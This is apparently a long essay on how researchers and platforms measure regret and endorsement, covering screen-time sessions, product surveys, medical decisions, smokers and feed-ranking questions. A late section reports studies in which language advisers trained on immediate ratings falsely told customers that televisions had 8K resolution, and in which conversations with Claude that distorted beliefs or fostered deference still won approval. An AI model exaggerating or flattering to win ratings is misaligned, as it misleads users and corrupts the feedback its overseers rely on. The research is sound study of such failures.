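Regret also seems to depend on what the session replaced. People regretted sessions between midnight and 10 a.m. more than sessions at other times, even after the researchers accounted for night sessions being longer. People also appeared to regret sessions more when they had just been using a work app, but that difference was small and could be due to chance.

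About 80% of the variation in regret was between sessions of the same person and only 20% between people. Some of that 80% is presumably noise, as one answer on a seven-point scale is a crude measurement, but either way a single rating tells a researcher very little about how Ruth compares with anybody else. Averages do better. If a person's sessions are like independent draws, the reliability of an average over *k* sessions is

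0.2*k* / (1 + 0.2(*k* − 1))

which is 0.2 for one session and reaches 0.8 at 16.

Even a reliable average of session ratings may miss a person's regret about a whole evening. A session in the study ended whenever the person closed the app or switched to another one, and half of the sessions lasted less than about a minute and a half. Ruth's two hours of videos might consist of thirty such sessions, with messages and a glance at the weather in between. She could truthfully report no regret about any of them and still regret the evening. A researcher who cares about the evening should ask about it directly, as Ahmed and colleagues did in a separate survey at the end of each day.

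### Wishing a product away

Some regret questions are about the product itself rather than what a person did. The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt and Will Johnson of the polling firm Harris asked 1,006 adults aged 18 to 27 whether they wished various products had never been invented. The Harris Poll reports that 47% said so of TikTok and 50% of X, but only 21% of the smartphone and 15% of YouTube. In *Gen Z Has Regrets*, Haidt and Johnson (2024) find such answers telling because people who dislike an ordinary product, such as ketchup, can choose not to buy it, so it is strange for people to use a product daily and wish it did not exist.

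A survey by the Irish researcher Eoin Whelan (2026) seems to contradict this. Marginal Revolution's *Do teens regret their social media use?* reproduces a post in which the psychologist Chris Ferguson describes it. Whelan asked 389 adults aged 20 to 24 who had used social media as teenagers to rate 20 possible regrets about their teenage years on a seven-point scale. Spending too much time on social media ranked 13th. The top three were not sticking up for oneself, being too self-conscious and not documenting memories. Regret about social media also did not predict how satisfied people were with their lives.

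Ferguson considers this a much better design than Haidt's "crude survey". It does have an advantage, because a list of regrets gives people something to compare social media with. But a rank depends on what else is on the list. If Whelan had replaced half the items with trivial regrets, social media would probably have risen several places without anybody regretting it more. A rank also doesn't show how strongly people feel. For example, if the top regret averaged 5.4 out of 7 and the 13th averaged 4.9, people would regret all thirteen quite a lot.

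The surveys differ even more in what they ask people to judge. Whelan's respondents judged the time they themselves had spent, while Haidt and Johnson's judged whether a product should exist. Someone who has never opened X can still wish that nobody had invented it. This difference is easy to lose when the results are reported. Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch, quoted in Willison (2025), call the answers "levels of regret", and The Express Tribune's *Gen Z surprisingly wish TikTok was never invented* (2024) reports that 47% of young adults "regret social media use". The same article says that 52% of respondents thought social media had benefited their lives and 29% thought it had harmed them.

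The session ratings suggest that people can regret time spent on a product without wishing the product didn't exist, and vice versa. YouTube had the lowest share of people wishing it away in the Harris survey, but the highest average regret per session in the study by Ahmed and colleagues, at 3.80. X had the highest share of people wishing it away, yet its sessions were among the least regretted, at 2.53. This comparison is weak because the session ratings came from only a few students, while the Harris survey was national, and those who rated X had chosen to use it. Still, the pattern makes sense, since someone can waste whole evenings on YouTube and be glad it exists when they need to repair a boiler.

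A person can also wish a product did not exist without regretting their own use of it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues show how this can happen in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. They offered college students money to deactivate their accounts and worked out how much each student would need, either to leave while everyone else stayed or to leave together with all the other participating students. The table gives the average amounts for users. A negative amount means that users would pay for the deactivation to happen.

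| Product | Payment wanted to leave alone | Payment wanted for everyone to leave |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | $55 | −$24 |
| Instagram | $47 | −$6 |
| Navigation and map apps | $49 | $17 |

If a TikTok user has these average values and her present situation counts as 0, leaving alone is worth −55 to her, because she would miss whatever her friends are watching and talking about. Everyone leaving is worth +24. Staying is clearly the better of the two choices she can make by herself, so she has no reason to regret it, but she would be happier if the product disappeared. Map apps do not show this pattern, which suggests that students were not just expressing a dislike of technology or of the experiment.

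The averages hide a good deal of disagreement. The median Instagram user still wanted to be paid $10 for everyone to leave, so the average of −$6 reflects a minority with strong feelings. The researchers also dropped more than a third of respondents for failing attention checks. Still, the money answers were broadly consistent with students' answers to a plain question about whether they would prefer a world with or without the platform. TikTok users who preferred a world without it would pay $42 on average for everyone to leave. But those who preferred a world with it would still pay $15, so even the plain question does not cleanly separate people who want the product from those who don't.

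Haidt and Johnson's 47% and Whelan's 13th place can therefore both be right. Many young adults may wish TikTok gone because of what it does to everyone, yet regret their own hours on it less than failing to stand up for themselves. To find out which of these Ruth feels, a researcher has to specify in the question what other people are doing: "Suppose the people you know had used the app just as they did. Do you wish you had used it less last month?" The researcher needs a separate question to find out whether she would prefer that nobody had the app.

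## When regret counts against a choice

A person can give opposite answers to a well-worded regret question about the same choice in different years. Regret also depends on how things happened to turn out and on what people imagine about the option they turned down. It therefore counts against a choice only to the extent that the choice itself caused it.

### Recent regrets and lifelong regrets

Gilovich and Medvec proposed in *The Temporal Pattern to the Experience of Regret* (1994) that people regret their actions more in the short term and their failures to act more in the long term. This would explain two findings that had seemed to conflict. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described two investors who each missed out on $1,200, one because he had switched shares and the other because he had not, and 92% of readers expected the one who had switched to feel more regret. But when people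 look back on their lives, they mostly regret things they did not do.

They gave several reasons to expect this. People can often fix the results of an action, for example by leaving a bad job, and they get used to what they can't fix. The fears that stopped them from acting seem weaker as the years pass. And the harm from a bad action is limited to what happened, whereas someone who never learned to dance can keep imagining what dancing would have brought.

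When Gilovich and Medvec asked 77 people, from students to nursing-home residents, about their biggest regrets in life, failures to act outnumbered actions by 63% to 37%. Fifteen of the regrets were about spending too little time with friends and relatives, and four were about spending time badly. At eighty, Ruth may well regret not calling her sister and never mention the videos she watched on those same evenings.

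In a more direct test, 32 people in Ithaca, New York, recalled their most regrettable action and inaction from the past week and said which they regretted more. They did the same for their whole lives. Two later studies repeated this test. The table gives the share who regretted the action more.

| Study | Recent regrets | Lifelong regrets |
|---|---|---|
| Gilovich and Medvec, 32 people | 53% | 16% |
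| Yeung, online sample | About half | About half |
| Richardson and Gilovich, 2,600 museum visitors | 58% | 51% |

The second row comes from Yeung (2021), *Revisiting the temporal pattern of regret in action and inaction*, the thesis behind a replication that Yeung and Gilad Feldman published in 2022. Yeung repeated four of the five original studies with 988 people, and three supported the original findings, with weaker effects. In the original telephone survey, 75% of people regretted inactions more than actions, and the new figure corresponds to about 62%. But the study that did not replicate was the only one of the four to compare people's own recent regrets with their lifelong ones. The two that showed a reversal over time used stories about imaginary students, so they show what people expect others to regret.

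In *A very public replication of the temporal pattern to people's regrets*, Richardson and Gilovich (2023) asked visitors to a Chicago museum to write on a card one action and one inaction they regretted, either from the last few days or from their whole lives. Visitors then hung the card on one of two pegs to show which they regretted more. The share choosing the action was seven percentage points lower for lifelong regrets than for recent ones. With so many visitors, that difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is far smaller than in the original study. Richardson and Gilovich call the result a partial replication and suspect that many visitors were children, who have had little time to build up regrets. Visitors may also have left out their worst regrets because the cards would hang on a museum wall.

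Regret probably shifts towards inactions over time, but too weakly to predict any one person's answer. These studies also asked people for their worst regret from the last week and from their whole lives. Those were usually different regrets, so the studies can't show whether Ruth will come to feel better or worse about a particular evening.

### Regretting restraint

The consumer researchers Ran Kivetz and Anat Keinan (2006) studied choices closer to Ruth's. In *Repenting Hyperopia*, they argue that people regret indulgence at first and restraint later, because guilt fades while the feeling of having missed out persists or grows. "Hyperopia" is their word for being too farsighted.

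In a working version of the article, Keinan and Kivetz report asking 63 airport travellers and park visitors to recall a time when they had to choose between work and pleasure. The researchers randomly assigned each person to recall choosing either work or pleasure, and to recall a choice from either last week or at least five years ago. People then rated how much they now regretted the choice, from 1 to 7.

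| What they had chosen | Choice made last week | Choice made at least five years ago |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Pleasure | 2.2 | 1.4 |

Guilt about choosing pleasure averaged 3.4 for recent choices and 1.7 for old ones, while the feeling of having missed out by working averaged 2.9 for recent ones and 4.3 for old ones. These averages support the long-run half of the claim, but the short-run half rests on a difference of 0.2, which was not significant. People may also have recalled more serious examples from long ago. Someone trying to remember a time years ago when they worked instead of having fun will probably think of something like missing a wedding, while their example from last week may be an evening of email.

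The winter-break study reduces this problem because everyone had to think about a whole holiday. One week after the break, 69 students considered how they had spent either that break or the one a year before. On a five-point scale, they rated three statements about having had too little fun, such as "I should have traveled more", and three about not having been virtuous enough, such as "I should have studied more". Students asked about the recent break agreed more with the statements about virtue, by 0.5 points on average, while those asked about the earlier break agreed more with the statements about fun, by 0.7 points.

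The reversal was smaller when the researchers asked students directly whether they regretted having too little self-control or too much. On a scale where 4 is neutral, the averages were 3.6 for the recent break and 4.2 for the earlier one. The 24 alumni who had graduated forty years earlier regretted too much self-control more than either student group did. But the researchers recruited them at a reunion, where people are likely to be thinking about the fun they had or didn't have. People whose careers suffered because they never studied are also less likely to attend.

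Suppose Ruth's sister is visiting and spends Sunday evening watching silly videos. Ruth has a report due on Monday, so she works instead of joining her. On Monday she hands in the report and regrets nothing. Five years later, her sister hasn't visited since, and Ruth can't remember what the report was about and wishes she had watched the videos. If she had watched them, she would quite likely have regretted it on Monday and been glad of it five years later. An interviewer would conclude that Ruth endorses restraint if they asked her on Monday, and the opposite if they asked five years later.

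Neither the earlier nor the later answer is correct just because of when Ruth gives it. By the later date she is calmer and can see the evening as part of her life, but she may also have forgotten the problems that joining her sister would have caused. Gilovich and Medvec describe an experiment in which students and recent graduates judged how much an extra, demanding course would have affected their grades, sleep and social lives. The graduates, who had left on average three and a half years before, expected less harm than current students did. Likewise, an older Ruth may feel sure that she could have finished the report at breakfast. The earlier answer has a weakness too, because the students who wished they had studied more had just started a new term and were perhaps already suffering the effects of their idle holiday.

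The finding also does little to justify Ruth's ordinary evenings. People in these studies wished they had chosen pleasures such as travel, celebrations and a better cruise. After two hours alone with her phone, Ruth may feel guilty the next morning and have nothing to remember later.

### Bad luck and imagined alternatives

Suppose two patients with the same illness accept the same operation on the same advice. One recovers and the other has a stroke. If only the second regrets her decision, the quality of the decision can't explain the difference, because both made the same one. Likewise, a reckless choice that happens to go well may leave no regret.

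People let the result of a decision affect how they judge it, even when they know the result shouldn't matter. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave students descriptions of medical decisions and gambles, including how they turned out. The students knew everything relevant that the decision makers had known, but they rated the thinking as better when the result was good. The first of these experiments had only 20 participants, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) reports a successful replication with 692. The participants judged written cases, so these experiments don't show how strongly results affect people's regret about their own choices.

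Evidence about people's own decisions is harder to interpret. In *Prevalence of long-term decision regret and associated risk factors*, Andersen, Butler and colleagues (2023) studied 748 people, mostly relatives, who had made decisions about life support for patients in intensive care. Six months later, the decision-makers' median score on the Decision Regret Scale was 15 out of 100. Scores were 10.1 points higher where the patient had died or become severely disabled, and no other factor in that analysis was significantly related to regret.

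Regret seems to follow the outcome here, but the outcome was not always separate from the choice, since 246 of the 267 patients who died in hospital did so after a decision to limit life support. A daughter who agreed to stop treatment may regret her father's death, her own agreement, or both. All the factors in the analysis together explained only about 6% of the variation in regret, so a bad outcome leaves most of it unexplained.

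A person's present mood may also affect whether they regret a choice. *Prevalence and determinants of decision regret in long-term prostate cancer survivors* reports on 3,408 German men who had their prostates removed an average of 16.5 years earlier. Of these men, 10.9% regretted choosing surgery. The odds of regret were 2.3 times as high for men with depressive symptoms, but only about 1.3 times as high for men whose blood tests suggested the cancer had come back. Depression may make people regret old decisions, though regretting an operation for years could also make someone depressed.

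Andersen and colleagues recognise regret about the option chosen, the outcome and the process of deciding. Because regret takes such different forms, Joseph-Williams, Edwards and Elwyn (2010) analysed the content of existing regret questionnaires in *The importance and complexity of regret in the measurement of 'good' decisions*. The Decision Regret Scale mostly measures regret about the option and the outcome. None of its five statements covers whether patients had enough time, understood the risks or had a say. The closest is that the decision was wise, but a widow may call a careful decision unwise because her husband died.

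The scale still picks up some problems with the process. *Time pressure predicts decisional regret in men with localized prostate cancer* links feeling rushed when choosing a treatment to higher scores later. But a doctor can't tell from a high score alone whether to give patients more time or a different treatment. In a trial with 240 prostate cancer patients, reported in *Does a decision aid for prostate cancer affect different aspects of decisional regret*, van Tol-Geerdink and colleagues added separate scales for regret about the process, the option and the outcome.

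Luck matters less when researchers compare large groups. Suppose 90% of patients do well on treatment A and 70% do well on treatment B. Suppose also that, on either treatment, half of the patients who do badly and 5% of those who do well regret their choice. Then 9.5% of patients regret choosing A and 18.5% regret choosing B. If the two groups were similar to begin with, the gap counts against B, although no single patient's regret shows that she chose badly.

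People also compare what happened with an alternative they may know little about. PsyPost's *New psychology research uncovers a hidden source of regret* (2022) describes an experiment in which people shortlisted two job candidates, hired one and later learned that person's true ability. Those who also learned the true ability of the candidate they had turned down felt less regret than those who didn't. One likely reason is that candidates who score well in a selection test have often been a little lucky, so the person hired turns out slightly worse than expected. The rejected candidate would often have disappointed too, but people who never learn this can go on believing they turned down someone excellent.

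### Smokers' regret and "lost pleasure"

American regulators had to decide what smokers' regret is worth in money. After a 2009 law gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over tobacco, the agency proposed graphic warnings on cigarette packs and compared their costs with their benefits. A smoker who quits because of a warning gains health but loses whatever he got from smoking. Economists measure this loss as consumer surplus, the most he would have paid for his cigarettes minus what they cost him. The FDA's analysis implied cutting the estimated health benefits by 50% or more to allow for this "lost pleasure".

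Textbook arithmetic shows how a figure like 50% can arise. Suppose Martin, a smoker, overlooks a health cost of $1 in every cigarette. When a warning corrects his mistake, he gives up the cigarettes that were worth between nothing and $1 more to him than their price. If their values are spread evenly over that range, he loses an average of 50 cents of pleasure for every dollar of health he gains.

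Critics of the FDA object to treating what Martin would pay as a measure of how much good smoking does him. Most smokers say they would not start again, and many started as adolescents, feel addicted and worry about dying early. If Martin buys cigarettes mainly because he can't stop, a warning that helps him stop takes away little he values. Researchers who surveyed 1,284 American smokers in 2015 combined regret, perceived addiction and plans to quit into one index. They placed 59.8% in the most discontented group and 3.6% in the least discontented. The most discontented group is rather broad, since it includes people who planned to quit "someday, but not within the next year".

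The economist David Cutler and his colleagues proposed a compromise. They would estimate how much a rational person would smoke by looking at smokers who seem well informed and in control, such as college graduates or people who are not heavily dependent on nicotine. For a hypothetical regulation, this method gave a deduction of 5% to 20%, probably towards the lower end. If a rule had a health benefit of $100 million, it would be worth $50 million after a 50% deduction, but $80 million to $95 million after Cutler's.

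The argument for a larger deduction is that someone can regret starting to smoke without regretting smoking now. A warning can only change what Martin does from now on. In surveys, smokers say they continue for enjoyment as well as to relieve cravings. Similarly, someone who regrets buying a house in a dull town can still lose something if the council demolishes it.

This argument seems right, so regret about starting can't justify a deduction of zero. But it doesn't support 50% either, because that figure assumes every purchase shows what smoking is worth to the buyer, which is the point in dispute. People's reports of how they feel before and after quitting would be better evidence. Ex-smokers do report being happier, but those who felt miserable without cigarettes may have gone back to smoking and dropped out of the comparison. In its later rule covering cigars and electronic cigarettes,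 the FDA instead asked how much people would have to be willing to pay in order for the benefits to cover the costs.

### Asking about the choice, the result and the alternative

A researcher should ask about the same choice at least twice, once within a day or two and again after its immediate downsides have passed. A month may be long enough for an evening of videos, but an operation may need a year or more. The question should name the occasion, such as "the Sunday you worked while your sister watched videos". Otherwise people may think of a different evening each time, as the people recalling work and pleasure probably did.

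The decision and its result need separate questions. Marcatto and Ferrante (2008), in *Regret and disappointment scale*, use the statement "I wish I had made a different choice" and a separate one about wishing that events beyond one's control had gone differently. Neither contains the word "regret", which people understand in different ways. People can still answer the first statement with hindsight, so it helps to add "given what you knew at the time". Asking once about the decision before the result is known is better still, because bad luck can't yet affect the answer.

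Finally, the researcher should ask what would have happened otherwise. These wordings are for Ruth's Sunday and are invented.

| When to ask | Question |
|---|---|
| Sunday night, before anyone has read the report | Have you thought about this evening as carefully as you wanted to? |
| Tuesday, and again a year later | Given what you knew on Sunday, do you wish you had chosen differently? |
| Tuesday, and again a year later | Are you sorry about how things turned out, whatever you think of your choice? |
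| Tuesday, and again a year later | What do you think would have happened if you had joined your sister? |

If facts about the alternative are available, the researcher can show them to the person and ask about the choice again. A patient who regrets surgery could see how similar patients fared with radiotherapy. Ruth might learn that her sister fell asleep ten minutes into the videos. If Ruth still wishes she had joined her, and says so both on Tuesday and a year later, that is good evidence against her choice. If she is sorry only because her manager cancelled the project on Monday morning, her regret reflects bad luck and doesn't count against the choice.

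## Endorsement questions in feedback interfaces

A company that runs a video feed can't expect Ruth to answer four careful questions about last Sunday when she is about to watch another video. It gets perhaps three seconds of her attention and one tap. It has to decide which videos to ask about, when to ask, what the tap should mean and what to assume about people who ignore the question.

Companies publish little about how they use endorsement questions. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a one-day workshop with 18 participants from seven large platforms, three universities and a research institute. Much of its evidence is what participants said about their own employers, so outsiders can't check it.

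### Which videos to ask about

The simplest method is to put a "see less like this" button under every video and count the presses. But on most platforms at most a few percent of users use such controls, and some press them strategically, for instance to report posts by people they disagree with. A survey that appears for a small random share of viewings gets far fewer answers, but the most eager users don't dominate them.

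The company still has to decide what to draw at random. Suppose Ruth's two hours consist of forty one-minute clips and two forty-minute films. A video drawn at random will be a clip 95% of the time, although the films take up two thirds of her viewing time. If the company cares about how she spends her time, it should pick a random minute and ask about what she was watching then. It should also ask about some whole sessions.

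Random sampling also misses videos that Ruth never saw. If the ranking has already filtered out everything she was unlikely to click on, her answers cover only what was left. The company has to show her a few videos that the ranking would have left out and ask about those too.

### At once or later

Ruth remembers a video well if the question appears as soon as it ends, but halfway through is too early to ask. In *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) use "tolerance" for what happens when people click out of curiosity, realise they aren't interested and carry on anyway. In two surveys, of 6,644 and 3,864 people, they found that tolerance was a recurring source of wasted time and frustration. When they changed a video platform's ranking so that such viewing no longer counted as plain interest, the share of users who returned the next day rose by up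 to 0.67%. This is only weak evidence that people endorsed what they saw, since people also return out of habit, as Zou and colleagues acknowledge.

Some platforms ask about the last session when the next one begins. A user might then answer at breakfast, when she knows whether she slept through her alarm. But people who have quit never see the question. If 40 of 100 users are unhappy and half of those leave, the share of happy users among the rest rises from 60% to 75% even though nothing has improved. A company that relies on delayed questions should also email the question to some of the people who left.

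### What a tap can mean

Platforms have used quite different questions, and a yes to one is not a yes to another.

| Question | What a yes may tell the company | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Is this post worth your time? | The person doesn't regret this item | Whether they would rather have done something else |
| Do you want to see more posts like this? | The person wants a feed with more of them | Which feature of the post they have in mind |
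| Is this post good for the world? | The person approves of the post's effects | Whether they want to want it |

None of these is a question about a want, though the first two are close to a regret question and a standing wish. A single tap also can't establish a considered judgment. It would help to show some users the regret question and others the question about future posts, and see where the answers differ.

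"Worth your time" is also a low bar. Workshop participants told Cunningham and colleagues that they struggled to get answers other than 4 or 5 on five-point scales. YouTube responded by making the options "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding". These options distinguish pleased viewers from delighted ones, but someone who found a video slightly dull has to give the same answer as someone who strongly regrets watching it.

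### People who never answer

Most people never see a survey about a particular post, and many who see one ignore it. Companies therefore train a model on the answers they have to predict the missing ones. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions account for about 4% of the variation in answers. A post whose predicted answer is one standard deviation above average will, on average, get an actual answer only 0.2 standard deviations above. Such a model may improve a feed across millions of choices, but it is a poor guide to whether a particular person endorses a particular video.

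A model trained on answers can also be misleading if the people who answer differ from those who don't. Ruth is probably least likely to stop for a survey when she is most absorbed, which is when her endorsement is most in doubt. Collecting more answers the same way won't fix this. The company could instead follow up with a random sample of the people who ignored the question and pay them to answer.

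Suppose that 100 of 1,000 people answer and 70 of them say yes. The company then pays 50 of the other 900 to answer, and 20 say yes. The best estimate for the whole group is 0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 40% = 43%. Payment may change the answers a little, but that is a smaller error than ignoring the 900 people who didn't answer at first.

### What platforms have learned

Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used surveys about individual items, but platforms that sent people to a workshop on the subject were probably more interested in it than most. The Knight-Georgetown Institute says the use of surveys as signals for recommendations is "far from pervasive".

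In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook used predicted answers to its "worth your time" question to help rank political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Several platforms found that at least one of their survey models correlated with people continuing to use the product, though Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence for this.

General satisfaction is much harder to shift. A large change to Facebook's ranking in 2018 raised the number of people reporting the highest satisfaction by only 0.5%, and a survey of 100,000 people found no difference in well-being. Questions about a feed should be narrow, because general ones could miss a real improvement.

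More worryingly, some companies try out wordings until they find one whose answers match quality scores they already have. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose "good for the world" because answers to it tracked other measures of misinformation. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a company can use its users' answers to justify a controversial change by looking for an innocuous question that produces the answers it wants.

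### Using surveys to find where engagement stops helping

A company that wanted only to make its users happy could still misread what they want from their behaviour. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a company to a host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest was hoping the host would take it away.

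In their model, each video has a probability *p* of carrying Ruth straight on to the next one without a decision. Otherwise her reflective side decides whether to stay. After each video there is a probability *q* that this side still wants more, so on average it wants 1/(1 − *q*) videos. But she watches

1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

In an invented example, *q* = 0.8, each video she wants is worth 2 to her, and watching any video means giving up other activities worth 1 to her.

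| | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos she wants | 5 | 5 |
| Videos she watches | 6 | 14 |
| Benefit of the session | 10 − 6 = 4 | 10 − 14 = −4 |

As *p* rises, Ruth's sessions get longer and worse. At *p* = 5/6 she watches ten videos and breaks even. Above that, the model assumes she foresees a bad evening and doesn't open the app, so the company sees her engagement rise steadily until she suddenly quits.

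Surveys produce too few answers to replace engagement data, but Kleinberg and colleagues show that they can help determine whether longer sessions are better. As sessions get longer, the average benefit eventually falls if *p* is larger than *q* and rises if *q* is larger. When the two are equal, the user wanted about half the videos in a session, so longer sessions are better only if a wanted video is worth more than twice what they give up to watch one. If survey answers rise with session length and then fall, that suggests the videos are valuable but hard to stop watching.

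In practice, long sessions also differ from short ones in other ways. Ruth may watch longest when she is ill, and rate the evening badly because of the illness. A company could test the effect of length by turning autoplay off for a random group and checking whether their shorter sessions get better answers. Kleinberg and colleagues also stipulate that the reflective side's preferences are the real ones. The survey can't confirm this, and an answer given at one in the morning may not come from the reflective side. Kleinberg and colleagues add that a company shouldn't simply minimise unwanted use, because people who never open the app also have no unwanted use.

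### A Twitter feed built from stated preferences

The best test of whether such a feed would look different is a February 2023 audit of Twitter, now X. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets that the platform's engagement ranking would have shown each of them, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it (yes, no or indifferent).

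The table compares the engagement ranking with the chronological feed, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about their opponents | −0.17 |
| Wanting such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

People in the study slightly preferred the engagement ranking overall, but they were less likely to want the political tweets it picked.

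Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same roughly twenty tweets. They scored a yes as 1, indifference as 0 and a no as −1, and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random. Compared with the engagement ranking, this feed was less angry, sad and partisan, and it made readers happier. But it became less partisan almost entirely by dropping tweets from the other political side. It also had less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards opponents.

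People may, on reflection, want to read attacks on their opponents, so it would be a mistake to treat this preference as a fault in the survey. Milli and colleagues suggest that political loyalties involve deliberate preferences as well as impulses. When they broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, the feed contained far less hostility and didn't show readers more tweets from their own side. That seems an improvement, but the ranking now also reflects the researchers' own aims.

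The answers also came from unusual conditions. In a preprint with the same title, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) report paying participants $10 for a survey of about thirty minutes. The question about wanting such tweets appears at the end of their list, after questions about whether the tweet was hostile and how angry it made the reader. People who have just reported being angry may be less willing to ask for more such tweets, an effect that a one-tap question in a feed would not have. A working platform would also have to predict people's answers to choose from thousands of posts, whereas this feed used answers that people had already given.

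### Who chooses the weight

Few people propose ignoring clicks altogether, so a company has to combine them with people's answers about what they endorse. Suppose it can show only one of two posts. The figures in this example are invented.

| | Probability of a click | Probability of endorsement | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Post B | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

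Post A wins on clicks alone, and B wins when the two count equally. If *w* is the weight on endorsement, the score is

(1 − *w*) × click probability + *w* × endorsement probability

and B wins whenever *w* is above 0.2.

The company's ranking team chooses *w*, usually based on which weights keep people coming back. Endorsement then counts only to the extent that it brings people back, so the team has little reason to give weight to what Ruth endorses, since she already comes back every night.

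The company can't set the weight from the survey because Ruth's answers are about the posts. If she endorses B, the company learns that she approves of it, but not how many clicks to give up for her approval. It could let her set the weight for her own feed with a slider, which is probably the fairest arrangement. But most people would still end up with the default. According to an internal Meta document that Cunningham and colleagues cite, only 0.72% of people chose to hide like counts when they had to turn the setting on, while 35% left them hidden when that was the default.

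Equal weights are not neutral either. Suppose the company stops counting every favourable answer and counts only "absolutely outstanding", and the endorsement probabilities fall to 0.10 for A and 0.15 for B. With equal weights, A now ranks first, by 0.20 to 0.175. This change reverses the ranking even though *w* is still a half and nobody has changed their mind about either post.

A company also chooses how much weight to give each kind of engagement, and some kinds are closer than others to what people say they value. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the stated values of 715 American users of X with the values expressed in posts. Posts from accounts they followed tended to match their values, with an average correlation of 0.30, but the values that the ranking promoted correlated with theirs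 at −0.15. People's likes and reposts matched their values fairly well, but their replies hardly did, perhaps because people reply to argue. X has reportedly given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like.

Cutting that weight would be an easy way to move the feed towards what people say they value. But only about 65 of the 961 recorded actions (6.8%) were replies, so the finding about them needs to be checked in a larger study. People's general values are also a rough guide to which posts they want to see, since someone who values tradition may not always want to read about it.

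### Rating an AI assistant before and after

Companies train AI assistants partly on people's ratings of their answers, a technique called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A thumbs-up takes more thought than a click, but people usually give it before they know whether the advice was good.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, compared immediate ratings with ratings given after the outcome by training small language models on each to advise on shopping, restaurants and courses. In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three on offer had it. The adviser trained on immediate ratings told the customer that two of them did, while the adviser trained on later ratings said that none did.

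Liang and colleagues scored each purchase by its real benefit to the customer. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying something unsuitable scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 when $800 would have been enough scored 0.8. As training on immediate ratings went on, satisfaction rose and real benefit fell below zero. When the judge saw what the customer ended up with before rating the adviser, satisfaction and real benefit both rose.

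The proposed explanation is that an immediate rating depends on what the customer expects. The adviser can change those expectations by exaggerating, but can't change whether the television has 8K resolution. For the same reason, a second model can simulate the outcome. Even if the simulation contains mistakes, the adviser gains nothing by misleading the customer.

In the main experiments, a language model played the customer and the judge as well. Liang and colleagues report that a study with real people also favoured the advisers trained with hindsight. This is good evidence that early ratings reward false promises, at least when the promises can be checked against facts. It is less clear that hindsight would help when the facts aren't in doubt. If an assistant drafts a message to Ruth's sister, Ruth can't check a specification to find out whether it was the message she wanted to send.

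Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an automated tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked. The tool looked for conversations that could distort a person's beliefs, or lead them to leave value judgments to Claude or act against their own values. Severe cases of the most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In one pattern, users asked for complete romantic messages, apparently sent them word for word, and came back for the next.

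In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. Some users who sent drafted messages later regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

These findings suggest that a thumbs-up is a poor sign of endorsement, but they don't show how often the two conflict. For privacy reasons, Sharma and colleagues could analyse only single conversations, so they saw regret only when somebody returned to the same conversation and mentioned it. People who were happy with their messages had little reason to report back, and people who regretted them may have stopped using the assistant. The ratings were also voluntary. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the high ratings could reflect a lasting wish to defer, and a person who hates writing romantic messages might endorse having the assistant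 write them.

To find out whether a thumbs-up reflects endorsement, a company could randomly select conversations in which the assistant drafted a personal message and ask the users for permission to follow up. A week later, it would ask them, "Given what you knew then, are you glad you sent it?" and separately, "Did it say what you meant?" It should email the questions so that they also reach people who have stopped using the assistant. If senders still endorse 70% of the messages that got a thumbs-up and 70% of those that didn't, a thumbs-up does not help predict endorsement.

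## Checking wording effects and stability

A company that asks people, a week after they sent a message, whether they are glad they sent it may still learn little from a yes. The wording of the question may have prompted that answer, or the same people might say no the following week. They might even accept a no as their own answer if somebody showed it to them as the one they had given. Researchers should test for all three problems before reporting that people endorse a want.

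### Respectable answers, agreement and order

"Should you want these videos less?" is a bad question because it is about a rule. Ruth can say yes because she thinks adults ought to read in the evening, even if she has no wish to want the videos less. The word "ideal" has a milder form of the same problem. Social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make one look good, is probably strongest when an interviewer is listening and everyone knows the respectable answer.

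Asking people whether they agree with a statement causes a different error, because some people agree with almost anything. This may have happened in the 2002 smoking survey. Earlier questions can also set the standard by which Ruth judges the videos, and no order is neutral because some question has to come first. If a survey first asks how long she slept, she will probably judge the videos by what they do to her sleep. If it first asks how tiring her job is, she may judge them by whether they relax her.

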